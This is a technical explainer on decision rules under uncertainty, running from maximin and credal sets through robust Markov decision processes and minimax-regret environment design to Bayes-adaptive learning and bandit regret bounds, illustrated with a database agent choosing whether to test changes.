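The game does show a close link between these rules and expected utility. If no other action or random mixture of actions does better than a given action in every state, then that action has the highest expected utility under some prior. We can show this by plotting each action as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the different states, and filling in the points for all random mixtures. The resulting shape is convex and doesn't overlap the region of points that would beat the given action in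 every state, so a flat surface can separate the two. The slopes of this surface give a non-negative weight for each state, and these weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are the prior.

So a rule that never picks an action beaten in this way always picks one that some expected-utility maximiser would choose. For example, minimax regret picks Test, which is best at q = 0.2 with the usual 4 to 1 split. An action that yields 89, 64 and −51 in the three states isn't best under any prior, because a coin toss between Run and Test yields 1 more on average in every state.

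However, the prior may differ from one decision to the next. After the shutdown option appears, minimax regret picks Defer, and no single prior makes Test strictly best before the change and Defer strictly best afterwards. Luce and Raiffa report that if a rule meets several of the conditions above, including Rubin's and a version of the one about added actions, it picks only actions that are best under one fixed prior over the given states. This is a much stronger property than having a suitable prior for each choice, and a designer who wants it ends up close to Savage's theory.

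### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Complete ignorance is rare. Suppose the evidence limits q to between 0.05 and 0.30, with the remaining probability still split 4 to 1. Expected utility is linear in q, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of that range.

| | q = 0.05 | q = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 82.4 | 34.4 |
| Test | 74.1 | 54.6 |
| Defer | 40 | 40 |

Maximin expected utility uses the lowest value in each row. With C for the credal set and EU_P(a) for the expected utility of a under a distribution P, the rule is

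max over a of min over P in C of EU_P(a),

and it picks Test, with 54.6. Luce and Raiffa trace the idea to I. J. Good in 1950, and to Hurwicz, who separately suggested treating the remaining distributions as if they were states and applying his own rule to them. With a weight of β on the best case, Run then scores 34.4 + 48β and Test 54.6 + 19.5β, so the agent runs the change only if β is above about 0.71.

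Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived maximin expected utility from axioms in 1989. They considered acts whose consequences can be lotteries with known odds, so an agent can mix two acts by tossing a coin between them. Four of their axioms are close to standard: the agent ranks all acts without cycles, small changes in the odds don't cause jumps in the ranking, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the agent prefers at least one act to another.

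The other two axioms are the distinctive ones. Ordinary expected utility requires that if the agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same consequence in every state. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, tossing a coin to choose between betting on black and betting on yellow wins with probability 1/3 whatever the split between black and yellow balls, whereas either bet alone might have no chance of winning.

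An agent meets these axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions, and the set is unique. Like Savage's prior, the set describes the agent's choices and may not match the evidence. Two agents with the same data could have different sets because one is more cautious.

The decision also depends heavily on the set. If the upper limit for q is 0.60 instead of 0.30, the lowest values are −23.2 for Run, 31.2 for Test and 40 for Defer, so the agent defers. The agent switches to Defer when the upper limit passes about 0.49, and the lower limit has no effect. Anyone who calls an agent optimal by this rule should therefore say where the upper limit came from.

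Two other rules use the same set but don't always pick a single action. The philosopher Isaac Levi called an action E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Run is best for q below about 0.12 and Test for the rest of the range, so both are E-admissible and Defer isn't. Levi then allowed the agent to choose between the E-admissible actions by a second criterion, such as the worst payoff, which favours Test.

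The economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent should prefer one action to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. By this rule, Test is better than Defer, but Run is not ranked against either. Bewley added that the agent keeps doing what it already does unless an alternative is better under every distribution. If the company usually defers, the agent will switch to testing, but if the company usually runs changes directly, the agent will continue to do so because testing is worse at q = 0.05.

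Bewley's rule can keep actions that E-admissibility removes. The action that pays 89, 64 and −51 has an expected utility of 84 − 135q. E-admissibility removes it because it is never the best of the three. But it beats Test at q = 0.05 and Run at q = 0.30, so neither of them beats it throughout the range. Bewley's rule therefore eliminates it only if the coin toss between Run and Test is also an option.

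Minimax regret can also use a credal set. One version calculates each action's average regret under every distribution in the set and picks the action whose largest average is smallest. The largest averages are 43.4 for Run, 23.2 for Test and 51.3 for Defer, so the agent tests. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, weight each distribution so that regret counts for less under distributions the agent takes less seriously.

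### Putting weights on the possible models

A credal set that ends at q = 0.30 fully includes that value and fully excludes q = 0.31. Luce and Raiffa raised this problem with Hurwicz's proposal, since some distributions in the set may be more reasonable than others. One could assign a probability to each distribution, but then someone could ask for a probability on those probabilities, and so on.

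Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji stopped after one extra level in their smooth model of 2005. The agent has a weight μ(P) for each distribution P and ranks actions by

Σ μ(P) · φ(EU_P(a)), summed over the distributions,

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with the averaged distribution. A φ that flattens out as expected utility rises makes the agent dislike actions whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. The weights describe what the agent believes and the curve describes its attitude, which maximin expected utility combines in a single set.

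Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.8 to q = 0.05 and 0.2 to q = 0.30. The average q is 0.10, so if φ is a straight line, Run is best, at 72.8 against 70.2 for Test. With φ(x) = −e^(−x/20), Run is equivalent to a guaranteed 60.4 and Test to a guaranteed 68.4, so the agent tests. As φ bends more and more sharply, the choice approaches that of maximin expected utility over every distribution with a positive weight, however small.

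Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two economists, developed an approach for an agent that has one reference model but doesn't fully trust it. An imaginary opponent may replace the reference distribution P with any other distribution Q, at a price that rises with the distance between them. The agent maximises

min over Q of [ EU_Q(a) + θ · Σ Q(s) ln(Q(s)/P(s)) ].

The sum is the relative entropy, which is 0 if Q equals P and grows as Q differs more from P. A large θ puts a heavy penalty on the opponent's changes to P, so it represents strong trust in the model. Solving for the minimum gives a simpler formula for an action's score: −θ ln Σ P(s) e^(−u(a, s)/θ).

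With a reference q of 0.05, the agent chooses each of the three actions in turn as trust falls. At θ = 200, Run scores 75.9 and Test 73.2, so the agent runs. At θ = 100, the scores are 65.4 and 72.2, so it tests. At that level, the opponent's best reply to Run raises the probability of a hidden dependency from 5% to about 26%, while its best reply to Test raises it only to about 10%, because the agent has less to lose. At θ = 10, Test scores 29.9, and the agent defers. The designer has to choose θ instead of drawing a boundary around a set, but θ is in units of utility and has no obvious natural value.

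### Whether maximin is too pessimistic

The best-known criticism of maximin is that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it. Economists raised this objection after the philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice. In Sunstein's example, one option offers a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life and a tiny chance of a terrible one, while the other is certain to turn out very badly or nearly terribly. Following maximin would mean refusing the first option because of its worst case, which would be absurd.

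Sunstein rejects the objection because the example supplies the probabilities that the rule's defenders say are missing. Utilities also reflect attitudes to known risks. For example, the company set the utility of Defer at 40 by comparing it with a gamble at 70 to 30. An agent can accept such gambles when it knows the odds and still use maximin when it doesn't, because pessimism about unknown probabilities is different from dislike of risk.

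He concedes that the objection has force if the agent knows a range and every probability in it is small. Maximin expected utility deals with that case. If q is between 0.0002 and 0.0005, the lowest expected utility of Run is about 91.9, so the agent runs the change, although under Wald's rule it would still defer. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, shows another way to limit the pessimism. If a set contains the true state with a probability of at least 1 − α, the agent gets at least the worst-case utility over that set with at least the same probability. If q is at most 0.05, the agent can leave the hidden dependency out of the set and choose Test, which yields at least 70 with a probability of at least 95%. If the company insists on 99%, the agent may have to put the hidden dependency back in the set, and it will then defer.

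Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little for gains above the minimum it can secure, and its other options could have outcomes it can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended precautions against environmental disasters on this basis, and added that the threat must be realistic. Critics reply that the rule is then trivial, since anyone would give up a gain they don't care about to avoid a catastrophe. Sunstein thinks it is a stronger objection that real precautions are often expensive and some create dangers of their own.

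He suggests asking how much better the worst case becomes and what the agent gives up for it. In the database example, moving from Run to Test improves the worst case by 100 and loses 20 if the model is right, which looks worthwhile even without a probability. Moving from Test to Defer improves the worst case by only 40, and loses 40 if the model is right and 30 if there is a minor difference. The case for Defer is much weaker, but Wald's rule ranks Defer above Test just as it ranks Test above Run.

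All of these results also assume that deferring is safe. Simeone points out that a designer can score deferral either with a fixed penalty or by the utility of the eventual outcome. If the person who takes over would miss the dependency half the time, the utility of Defer in that state is no longer 40, and maximin may select Test.

### What speaks for each rule

| Rule | What speaks for it | What the designer must supply |
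|---|---|---|
| Maximin | It guarantees a minimum, which matters most if anything lower is unacceptable and safety is cheap | A complete list of states, without exaggerated threats |
| Equal weights | It ranks actions consistently when options come and go | A reason for dividing the states in one particular way |
| Minimax regret | It limits how far the agent can fall short of the best action, and ignores gains and losses that no action affects | A fixed list of serious options |
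| Hurwicz's rule | It lets a company state how optimistic it wants the agent to be | The weight β, and a willingness to ignore middling outcomes |
| Maximin expected utility | It uses partial evidence and becomes ordinary expected utility when the set shrinks to one distribution | A defensible credal set |
| E-admissibility | It removes only actions that no distribution in the set supports | A credal set and a way to choose among the remaining actions |
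| Bewley's rule | It changes an established practice only if every distribution in the set favours the change | A credal set and a sensible default |
| Smooth model | It separates beliefs about the models from caution about them | Weights on the models and a curve φ |
| Penalty model | It protects a trusted model against moderate errors of any form | A reference model and a value for θ |

A designer who can't decide between several rules might combine them by majority vote, but Luce and Raiffa show that this can fail to produce a winner. In their example, three actions have payoffs (2, 12, −3), (5, 5, −1) and (0, 10, −2), and the rules are maximin, equal weights and Hurwicz's rule with β = 1/4. Two of the three rules rank the first action above the second, two rank the second above the third, and two rank the third above the first.

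The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise that avoids this circularity. The agent maximises expected utility under its best-guess prior, but considers only actions whose largest regret stays below a limit. With a best guess of q = 0.05 and a limit of 50, this excludes Run and Defer, so the agent tests. With a limit of 150, it runs the change. The limit should depend on how much the company trusts the best guess, and two recorded changes give it little reason to trust it.

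## Planning many steps ahead with a set of possible models

A database agent that makes a change every day needs a policy that allows for outages lasting several days. The earlier calculation for this case assumed the agent knew that q was 0.05. If it knows only a range for q, it can apply maximin expected utility to whole policies, usually by modelling the problem as a robust Markov decision process. Iyengar (2002) worked out much of the theory in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui independently reached some of the same results. Both papers appeared in journals in 2005.

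A robust Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, rewards and discount factor, but it has a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities instead of a single list. If V(π, P) is the value of policy π when P is true, the agent looks for

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P).

Iyengar showed that, under a condition on the set, the best achievable value satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation:

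V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ].

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over the next state that is consistent with the evidence when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent can start from any guess for V, find the worst distribution for each state and action under that guess, pick the best action against those distributions, and use the resulting values as its next guess. As in the ordinary case, each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ.

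Suppose q is between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.01, always running the change is worth about 873 and always testing is worth about 772. At 0.05, running is worth about 710 and testing about 741. Both policies are worth less as q rises, so the robust agent plans for q = 0.05 and tests. It would run the change if the upper limit were below about 0.039.

Iyengar builds these sets from confidence regions, which are ranges that past data support at a chosen confidence level. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the worst-case guarantee then holds with at least that level of confidence, as it does for a single decision.

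### Why the worst case has to separate

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This gives the right answer if the set is rectangular, a term that Iyengar took from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. In a rectangular set, any combination of the distributions allowed at individual states and steps is also allowed, so the choice of distribution at one step doesn't restrict the choices at later steps.

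Designers can still decide whether Nature may choose separately for each action. Suppose the agent can send a backup by either of two routes. Route A works with probability p and route B with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. If Nature may choose a different p for each route, it can make both fail every time. If the same p must apply to both, the agent can pick a route by tossing a coin and succeed half the time whatever p is. Suilen and Pérez (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that an agent never needs to randomise when Nature may choose separately for each action. If Nature may choose separately for each state but not for each action, the agent may need to randomise, but it can still ignore its history as long as the set of possible models for each state is convex.

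Convexity determines here whether the agent can benefit from experience. Suppose one route always works and the other always fails, so p is 0 or 1. If each success earns 1 and γ = 0.9, tossing a coin every day is worth 5. But one attempt reveals which route works, so an agent that picks a route at random on the first day and uses the working one from then on gets 9.5. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best policy may have to depend on history. If p can also be 1/2, as convexity would require, the guarantee falls to 5, because the routes may be equally good, leaving the agent nothing useful to learn.

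Sets that aren't rectangular can be very hard to work with. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy for a general set is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Grand-Clément adapts a proof from Joel Goh and coauthors to show that even calculating the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard.

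The proof uses a map of n towns connected by one-way roads. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road, and the probabilities must add up to 1 both on the roads into each town and on the roads out of it. The agent makes no choices and earns 1 each time it is in its home town, so Nature tries to keep it away. Nature can reduce the agent's visits to exactly one every n steps only if there is a round trip that passes through every town once. Calculating the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a trip exists, and deciding that is a well-known NP-hard problem. The proof depends on the constraint on incoming roads, which links Nature's choices in different towns. Rectangularity forbids such links.

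Suilen and Pérez show that a computer can evaluate a fixed policy in polynomial time if the set of models is rectangular and defined by linear inequalities, and Nature may choose separately for each action. Polynomial time means that the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. If the discount factor is also fixed, a standard method finds the best policy in polynomial time.

Some sets that aren't rectangular may also be manageable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers sets with one overall limit on how far the probabilities may stray from a reference model, and argues that an earlier hardness proof doesn't apply to them because it requires much larger sets. However, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that if a Bellman equation solves a non-rectangular model,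 one can construct a rectangular set that gives the same results. This limits how far designers can depart from rectangularity while still using a Bellman equation.

### What rectangularity costs

Suppose the agent can move a database to a new system in two stages, both of which must succeed. The company split a fixed testing budget between the stages, but the agent doesn't know how much went to each. The first stage succeeds with probability t and the second with probability 1.2 − t, where t is between 0.5 and 0.7. A successful move is worth 1 and a failed move 0.

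The move succeeds with probability t(1.2 − t), which is 0.36 if the budget was split evenly and 0.35 at either extreme, so the true worst case is 0.35. A rectangular set allows the probability for each stage to vary separately, so both can be 0.5, and the worst case becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent also has a safe option worth 0.30, planning for the rectangular worst case leads it to choose that option, even though moving the database is better for every possible value of t.

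The error grows with the length of the plan. If the agent has to complete five such moves in a row with the same t, the true worst case is 0.35^5, which is more than five times the rectangular figure of 0.25^5.

Iyengar warned that rectangularity is "not always appropriate" and is particularly troublesome when there is no last step. Nature can then change an unknown feature of the environment that should be fixed, such as a company's budget split, each time the agent returns to a state. He also showed that the effect isn't serious if the agent may use only stationary policies, which choose in the same way every time the agent reaches a given state. But such an agent can't use what it learns along the way.

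### When new evidence overturns the plan

Using a more accurate set that isn't rectangular causes a different problem, as Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones illustrates. Suppose the agent must choose between two of the earlier bets, one paying $100 on "black or yellow" and the other paying $100 on "red or yellow". After the draw but before the payout, someone will say whether the ball is yellow. The table shows the lowest probability of winning each bet before and after this announcement.

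| | Before the draw | After "not yellow" | After "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The middle column comes from applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set. If b is the prior probability of black, the probability of red after "not yellow" is (1/3) / (1/3 + b). This runs from 1/3, if there are no yellow balls, to 1, if there are no black ones. The updated probability of black runs from 0 to 2/3.

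A maximin agent therefore prefers "black or yellow" before the draw. If it then hears "not yellow", it prefers the other bet, and if it hears "yellow", it is indifferent. The agent knows when it chooses that it won't prefer its original bet after either report. This is called dynamic inconsistency.

The agent can lose money this way. Suppose it starts with "red or yellow" and pays $10 to swap to "black or yellow". If it then hears "not yellow", it pays another $10 to swap back and ends up with its original bet and $20 less. If it hears "yellow", both bets win and it has wasted $10. An agent that foresees the second swap could avoid it by refusing to hear the report, and would pay up to $33 to do so.

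The same thing can happen in a robust Markov decision process. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, a coin toss sends the agent to a billing job or a reporting job. The rewards at both depend on an unknown number p between 0 and 1. The billing job gives a reward of 1 − p. At the reporting job, the agent can decline and get 0 or accept and get 2p − 1. Before the toss, its best plan is to accept half the time, because accepting gives the highest reward when the billing job gives the lowest. This plan guarantees an average of 1/4, whereas always declining guarantees only 0. But once the agent knows it has the reporting job, it prefers to decline, because accepting could give it a reward of −1.

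Evidence can also make a set of beliefs less precise. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and the agent has no idea how likely a hidden dependency is, so the dependency's probability q can be anything from 0 to 1. A colleague who knows both facts says "match" if the coin shows heads and there is a dependency, or if it shows tails and there isn't. Otherwise, the colleague says "no match". The probability of heads is 1/2 before the report, q after "match", and 1 − q after "no match". Either report therefore widens the agent's belief about heads from a single number to the whole range from 0 to 1.

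The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. The agent updates each distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, and the updated distributions give a wider range of probabilities for heads. This range arguably describes what the agent knows accurately, because the report ties the coin to something the agent knows nothing about. But the lowest expected value of a $100 bet on heads falls from $50 to $0, so the agent would pay to avoid hearing free evidence.

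### Rectangular beliefs or commitment

Epstein and Schneider showed how an agent with several priors can avoid reversals by using a rectangular set. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". A rectangular set has to allow every combination of these, so the probability of red, which is their product, runs from 1/9 to 1. Because the set now allows red to be certain, the lowest probability of winning a bet on "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, while the lowest for "red or yellow" stays at 1/3.

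The agent now prefers "red or yellow" both before the draw and after "not yellow", so the reversal disappears. However, it no longer makes one of the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment. Its set of models also includes an urn with only red balls, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

Whether the set needs enlarging depends on what the agent will observe. If the agent will learn whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because the probability of red is exactly 1/3 and the probability of black given "not red" can be anything from 0 to 1. A developer who uses this remedy therefore has to know in advance what the agent will observe and in what order.

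Alternatively, the agent can choose a policy before the draw and commit to it. It then sticks with "black or yellow" after hearing "not yellow", which preserves its original guarantee of 2/3. But its behaviour now depends on possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. If it had been offered the bets only after hearing "not yellow", it would have chosen red on the same evidence. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements an update designed to prevent reversals by tracking the value of outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.

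The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that these difficulties are a reason not to treat the usual Ellsberg choices as rational. If the agent updates every prior, it can reverse its own decisions. If it foresees this, it may be willing to pay to avoid information. If it sticks to its plan, its later choices depend on bets it has already made, much as people keep spending on a failed project because they have already spent money on it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested that people in Ellsberg's experiments were misapplying a habit that is sensible in everyday life, being wary of bets at unknown odds because the person offering the bet may know more than they do.

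Marciano Siniscalchi replied that an agent with these preferences can't have every attractive property at once, and that giving one up needn't be irrational. An agent that can predict its later choices can plan around them, and can bind itself by avoiding information. Klaus Nehring agreed that existing theories hadn't shown the usual choices to be rational, but defended the search for decisions that hold up across many priors. He thought such decisions could reasonably depend on the context.

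Software can commit to a policy more easily than people can, because a developer can fix the policy before the agent runs. Commitment makes most sense when the developer trusts the original set of models and the problem is small enough to solve without the robust Bellman equation. In larger problems, a rectangular set may be the only practical choice, and the developer should then check how much of the agent's caution comes from combinations that can't occur.

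### Training methods as decision rules

Developers often get a policy by training an agent in many simulated environments instead of solving an equation. How they select those environments determines which decision rule the policy approximates.

| How training selects environments | Rule that the policy approximates |
|---|---|
| At random from a fixed distribution | Expected utility, with that distribution as the prior |
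| An adversary tries to lower the agent's reward | Maximin expected utility |
| An adversary tries to raise the agent's regret | Minimax regret |

An adversary that only tries to lower the reward can build mazes with no way out. Every policy fails in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing from it. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues gave the name "unsupervised environment design" to the problem of producing training environments automatically. Their method, PAIRED, selects environments by regret rather than by low reward. An impossible maze causes no regret, because no policy could have done better. To estimate regret, they trained a second agent and measured how much more reward it earned than the first. The adversary therefore looks for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet.

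*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In one task, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. A policy of always going to that corner does well in training but badly when the cheese is elsewhere.

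They proved that training on random mazes can't rule out the policy of going to the corner if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 0.5% of training mazes. Going to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward may produce this policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after deployment, the policy could lose as much as 0.9 on average.

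Minimax regret training would expose the policy's failures, because the adversary would choose the mazes where they occur. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within 0.01 of the lowest achievable maximum regret is also within 0.01 of the best average return for any mix of the same mazes. This result assumes that the agent can see the whole maze, so that some policy has zero regret in every maze. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the maze.

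They then trained agents on three tasks in small grid mazes. The first was the corner task, and the second had cheese that was usually on a dish. The third had keys that open chests, and an agent might learn to collect far more keys than it needs. The share of revealing mazes in the training distribution ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and 100%. They tested the agents on 256 revealing mazes.

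Agents trained on random mazes learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless at least about 10% of the mazes were revealing. In the dish task, 1% was enough. In the corner task, every regret-based method led to the right goal at 1%, and some did at lower percentages. The most successful method made new mazes by editing those with high regret, and calculated the best possible reward in each maze exactly. It led to the right goal in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes was revealing.

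That method relied on an exact solution for every maze, which developers rarely have. A more practical version estimated the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent had earned in the same maze. In the key task, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimates were too low in the mazes that mattered most. The editing method then did worse than training on random mazes. The methods also struggled when the training distribution had no revealing mazes, although editing could still prevent the problem if the edits could create them. An adversary can't select an environment that the simulator can't produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes.

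Another weakness of minimax regret training is that it can stall when some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, the adversary selects only environments where regret can't fall further. For example, if the agent can't see which of two doors leads to the exit, the adversary may keep choosing mazes with such doors. The agent then stops improving in other mazes that it could still learn to solve. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter standard that only some minimax regret policies meet. In their experiments, an algorithm based on this standard kept learning after ordinary minimax regret training had stalled.

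Training in simulation also requires a simulator that is close to the real environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) notes that most work on learning in robust Markov decision processes trains the agent on a central model and allows only for environments within a certain distance of it. The paper instead studies an agent that learns from the real environment, while Nature chooses from an unknown set of distributions and may react to the agent's past actions. It compares the agent's reward with the highest reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the set.

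For problems that consist of repeated episodes, they prove a bound on the average shortfall per episode that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. Halving the bound takes about four times as many episodes, compared with eight times under an earlier result. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time method could match its rate.

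## Setting a standard for an agent that must learn its environment

An agent that doesn't fully know its environment has to spend time learning about it. If we compare it with an agent that already knows the environment, this time looks like a mistake, even when learning is the best thing the first agent can do.

Suppose the database agent has ten backups to make and a choice of two tools. The old tool earns 0.5 per backup. The new tool is good with probability 0.3, in which case it earns 1 on every backup. Otherwise it earns 0 on every backup.

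| | New tool good | New tool bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know in advance which tool is better | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Try the new tool once, then keep the better one | 10 | 4.5 | 6.15 |
| Never try the new tool | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Trying once is the Bayes-optimal policy, meaning it has the highest expected utility under the agent's prior when we account for what the agent will learn as it acts. An informed agent expects 0.35 more. No policy can remove this gap, because the agent can earn 10 when the new tool is good only if it uses that tool for the first backup, and doing so loses 0.5 in the 70% of cases where the tool is bad.

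Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how much work is left. If n backups remain and the new tool is good with probability p, trying it is better on average when p is above 1/(n + 1). At p = 0.3, at least three backups must remain. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent on a racing track that must brake a few times to learn how slippery the surface is, even though this slows its first run.

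### Planning over beliefs

An agent can plan its own learning by treating its belief as part of the state. This turns the problem into a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which each state is a pair (s, b) of an ordinary state and a belief about the environment. If the rewards are known, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′, b′) ].

Here P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of the next state, averaged over the models the agent considers possible, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on s′. If the rewards are unknown, observing them also changes the belief. The new tool earns 0.3 on average the first time, less than the old tool's 0.5. But the trial also changes the belief, and the remaining nine backups are then worth 9 if the trial succeeds and 4.5 if it fails. The total is 0.3 × (1 + 9) + 0.7 × (0 + 4.5) = 6.15. The agent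 needs no separate bonus for curiosity, because the equation already includes the value of what it learns.

The drawback is the number of beliefs the agent must consider. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* calculates that if every state can follow every other, each step multiplies the number of reachable pairs of state and belief by the number of states. With ten states, planning ten steps ahead involves about ten billion pairs.

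Bandit problems are an important exception. In each round, the agent picks one of K arms and receives a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that an agent with discounted rewards and independent arms can act optimally by calculating a number for each arm separately and always picking the arm with the highest number. This number, the Gittins index, is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the agent can get by using the arm until a stopping point of its choice. If the agent can hold 100 possible beliefs about each of ten arms, it needs only 1,000 indices, whereas a single plan for all the arms would have to cover 100^10 combinations.

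For the old tool, the index is 0.5. For the new tool, the best stopping rule is to stop after the first try if it earns 0 and otherwise never stop, which gives an index of 0.3 / (1 − 0.7γ). This is about 0.81 at γ = 0.9, so the agent tries the new tool. At γ = 0.5 it is about 0.46, so the agent keeps the old one. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) makes the general point that an agent has little reason to explore if it puts little weight on the future.

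Gittins' method works because the arms that the agent doesn't use don't change. In most other problems, an action changes which choices come next, and the agent has to approximate. The algorithm in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) repeatedly draws a model from the agent's current belief and simulates a possible future in it. Its choices converge to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but a real agent can run only a limited number.

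### Cumulative regret and its limits

Many researchers measure learning against the informed agent anyway, and ask how fast the shortfall grows. For a bandit whose best arm earns μ* on average, the cumulative regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = T · μ* − expected total reward over the T rounds.

This is the same regret as in the minimax regret rule, applied to a whole learning process. One can calculate it for a fixed environment or average it over a prior. In the tool example, trying once has a regret of 0 if the new tool is good and 0.5 if it is bad, and the average over the prior is the gap of 0.35. Never trying has a regret of 5 if the new tool is good, and the regret grows with every further backup.

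Regret also equals the number of times the agent uses each inferior arm, multiplied by how much worse that arm is than the best one. A lower limit on these uses is therefore a lower limit on regret. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how to sample from several treatments or manufacturing processes so as to make the expected total as large as possible. They found that an agent has to use each inferior arm a at least about

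ln T / KL(a, a*)

times when T is large, where KL(a, a*) is the relative entropy between the rewards of that arm and those of the best arm. The result applies to any agent whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T in all environments of the given kind. This condition rules out an agent that always picks the same arm and happens to be right.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose one tool works 60% of the time and another 50%. The agent must also do well in an environment that is identical except that the second tool works slightly more than 60% of the time. Wrongly giving up on that tool there would lose an amount proportional to T, so the chance of this error has to shrink roughly as 1/T. That takes about ln T units of evidence, and each use of the inferior tool supplies about 0.0204 units on average. The agent therefore needs about 450 uses over 10,000 rounds, for a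 regret of about 45, and about 680 uses over a million rounds. In the backup example, a single trial is conclusive, so the regret doesn't grow with T.

The worst case looks much less favourable. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) cites the result that for every policy and every number of rounds T, some environment with K arms and rewards of −1 and 1 gives a regret of at least √(KT)/10. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains the square root with a case in which all arms but one give a reward half the time, and the remaining arm does so slightly more often, by √(K/T). If an agent divides its rounds evenly, it uses each arm T/K times, and the random error in each arm's average is about as large as the best arm's advantage. The agent therefore misses the best arm in a large share of the T rounds and loses √(K/T) in each, for a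 total of about √(KT).

These two results don't contradict each other. Lai and Robbins fix the environment and let T grow, so any difference between the arms eventually becomes easy to detect. The square-root bound applies to the hardest environment for each fixed T. A regret bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind it is.

### Optimism and random sampling

Two simple methods come close to these limits without planning over beliefs. The upper-confidence method works as follows:

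1. Use each arm once.
2. For each arm, add √(2 ln t / n) to its average reward so far, where t is the number of rounds and n is how often the agent has used that arm.
3. Use the arm with the highest sum, record the reward, and go back to step 2.

Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has averaged 0.6 over 80 uses and another has averaged 0.5 over 20. The sums are about 0.94 and 1.18, so the agent uses the second arm, whose average is lower but more uncertain. The agent earns a high reward if the optimism is justified, and otherwise it learns something that lowers the arm's score, which can't happen very often. For a version of the method with rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy gives 8√(KT ln T) + 3K as an upper bound on regret in any environment. A second bound grows only with ln T but is inversely proportional to the gap between the best arm and the next best.

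The other method, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933 and starts from a prior:

1. Draw one possible environment at random from the current belief.
2. Use the arm that would be best in that environment.
3. Update the belief with the observed reward, and go back to step 1.

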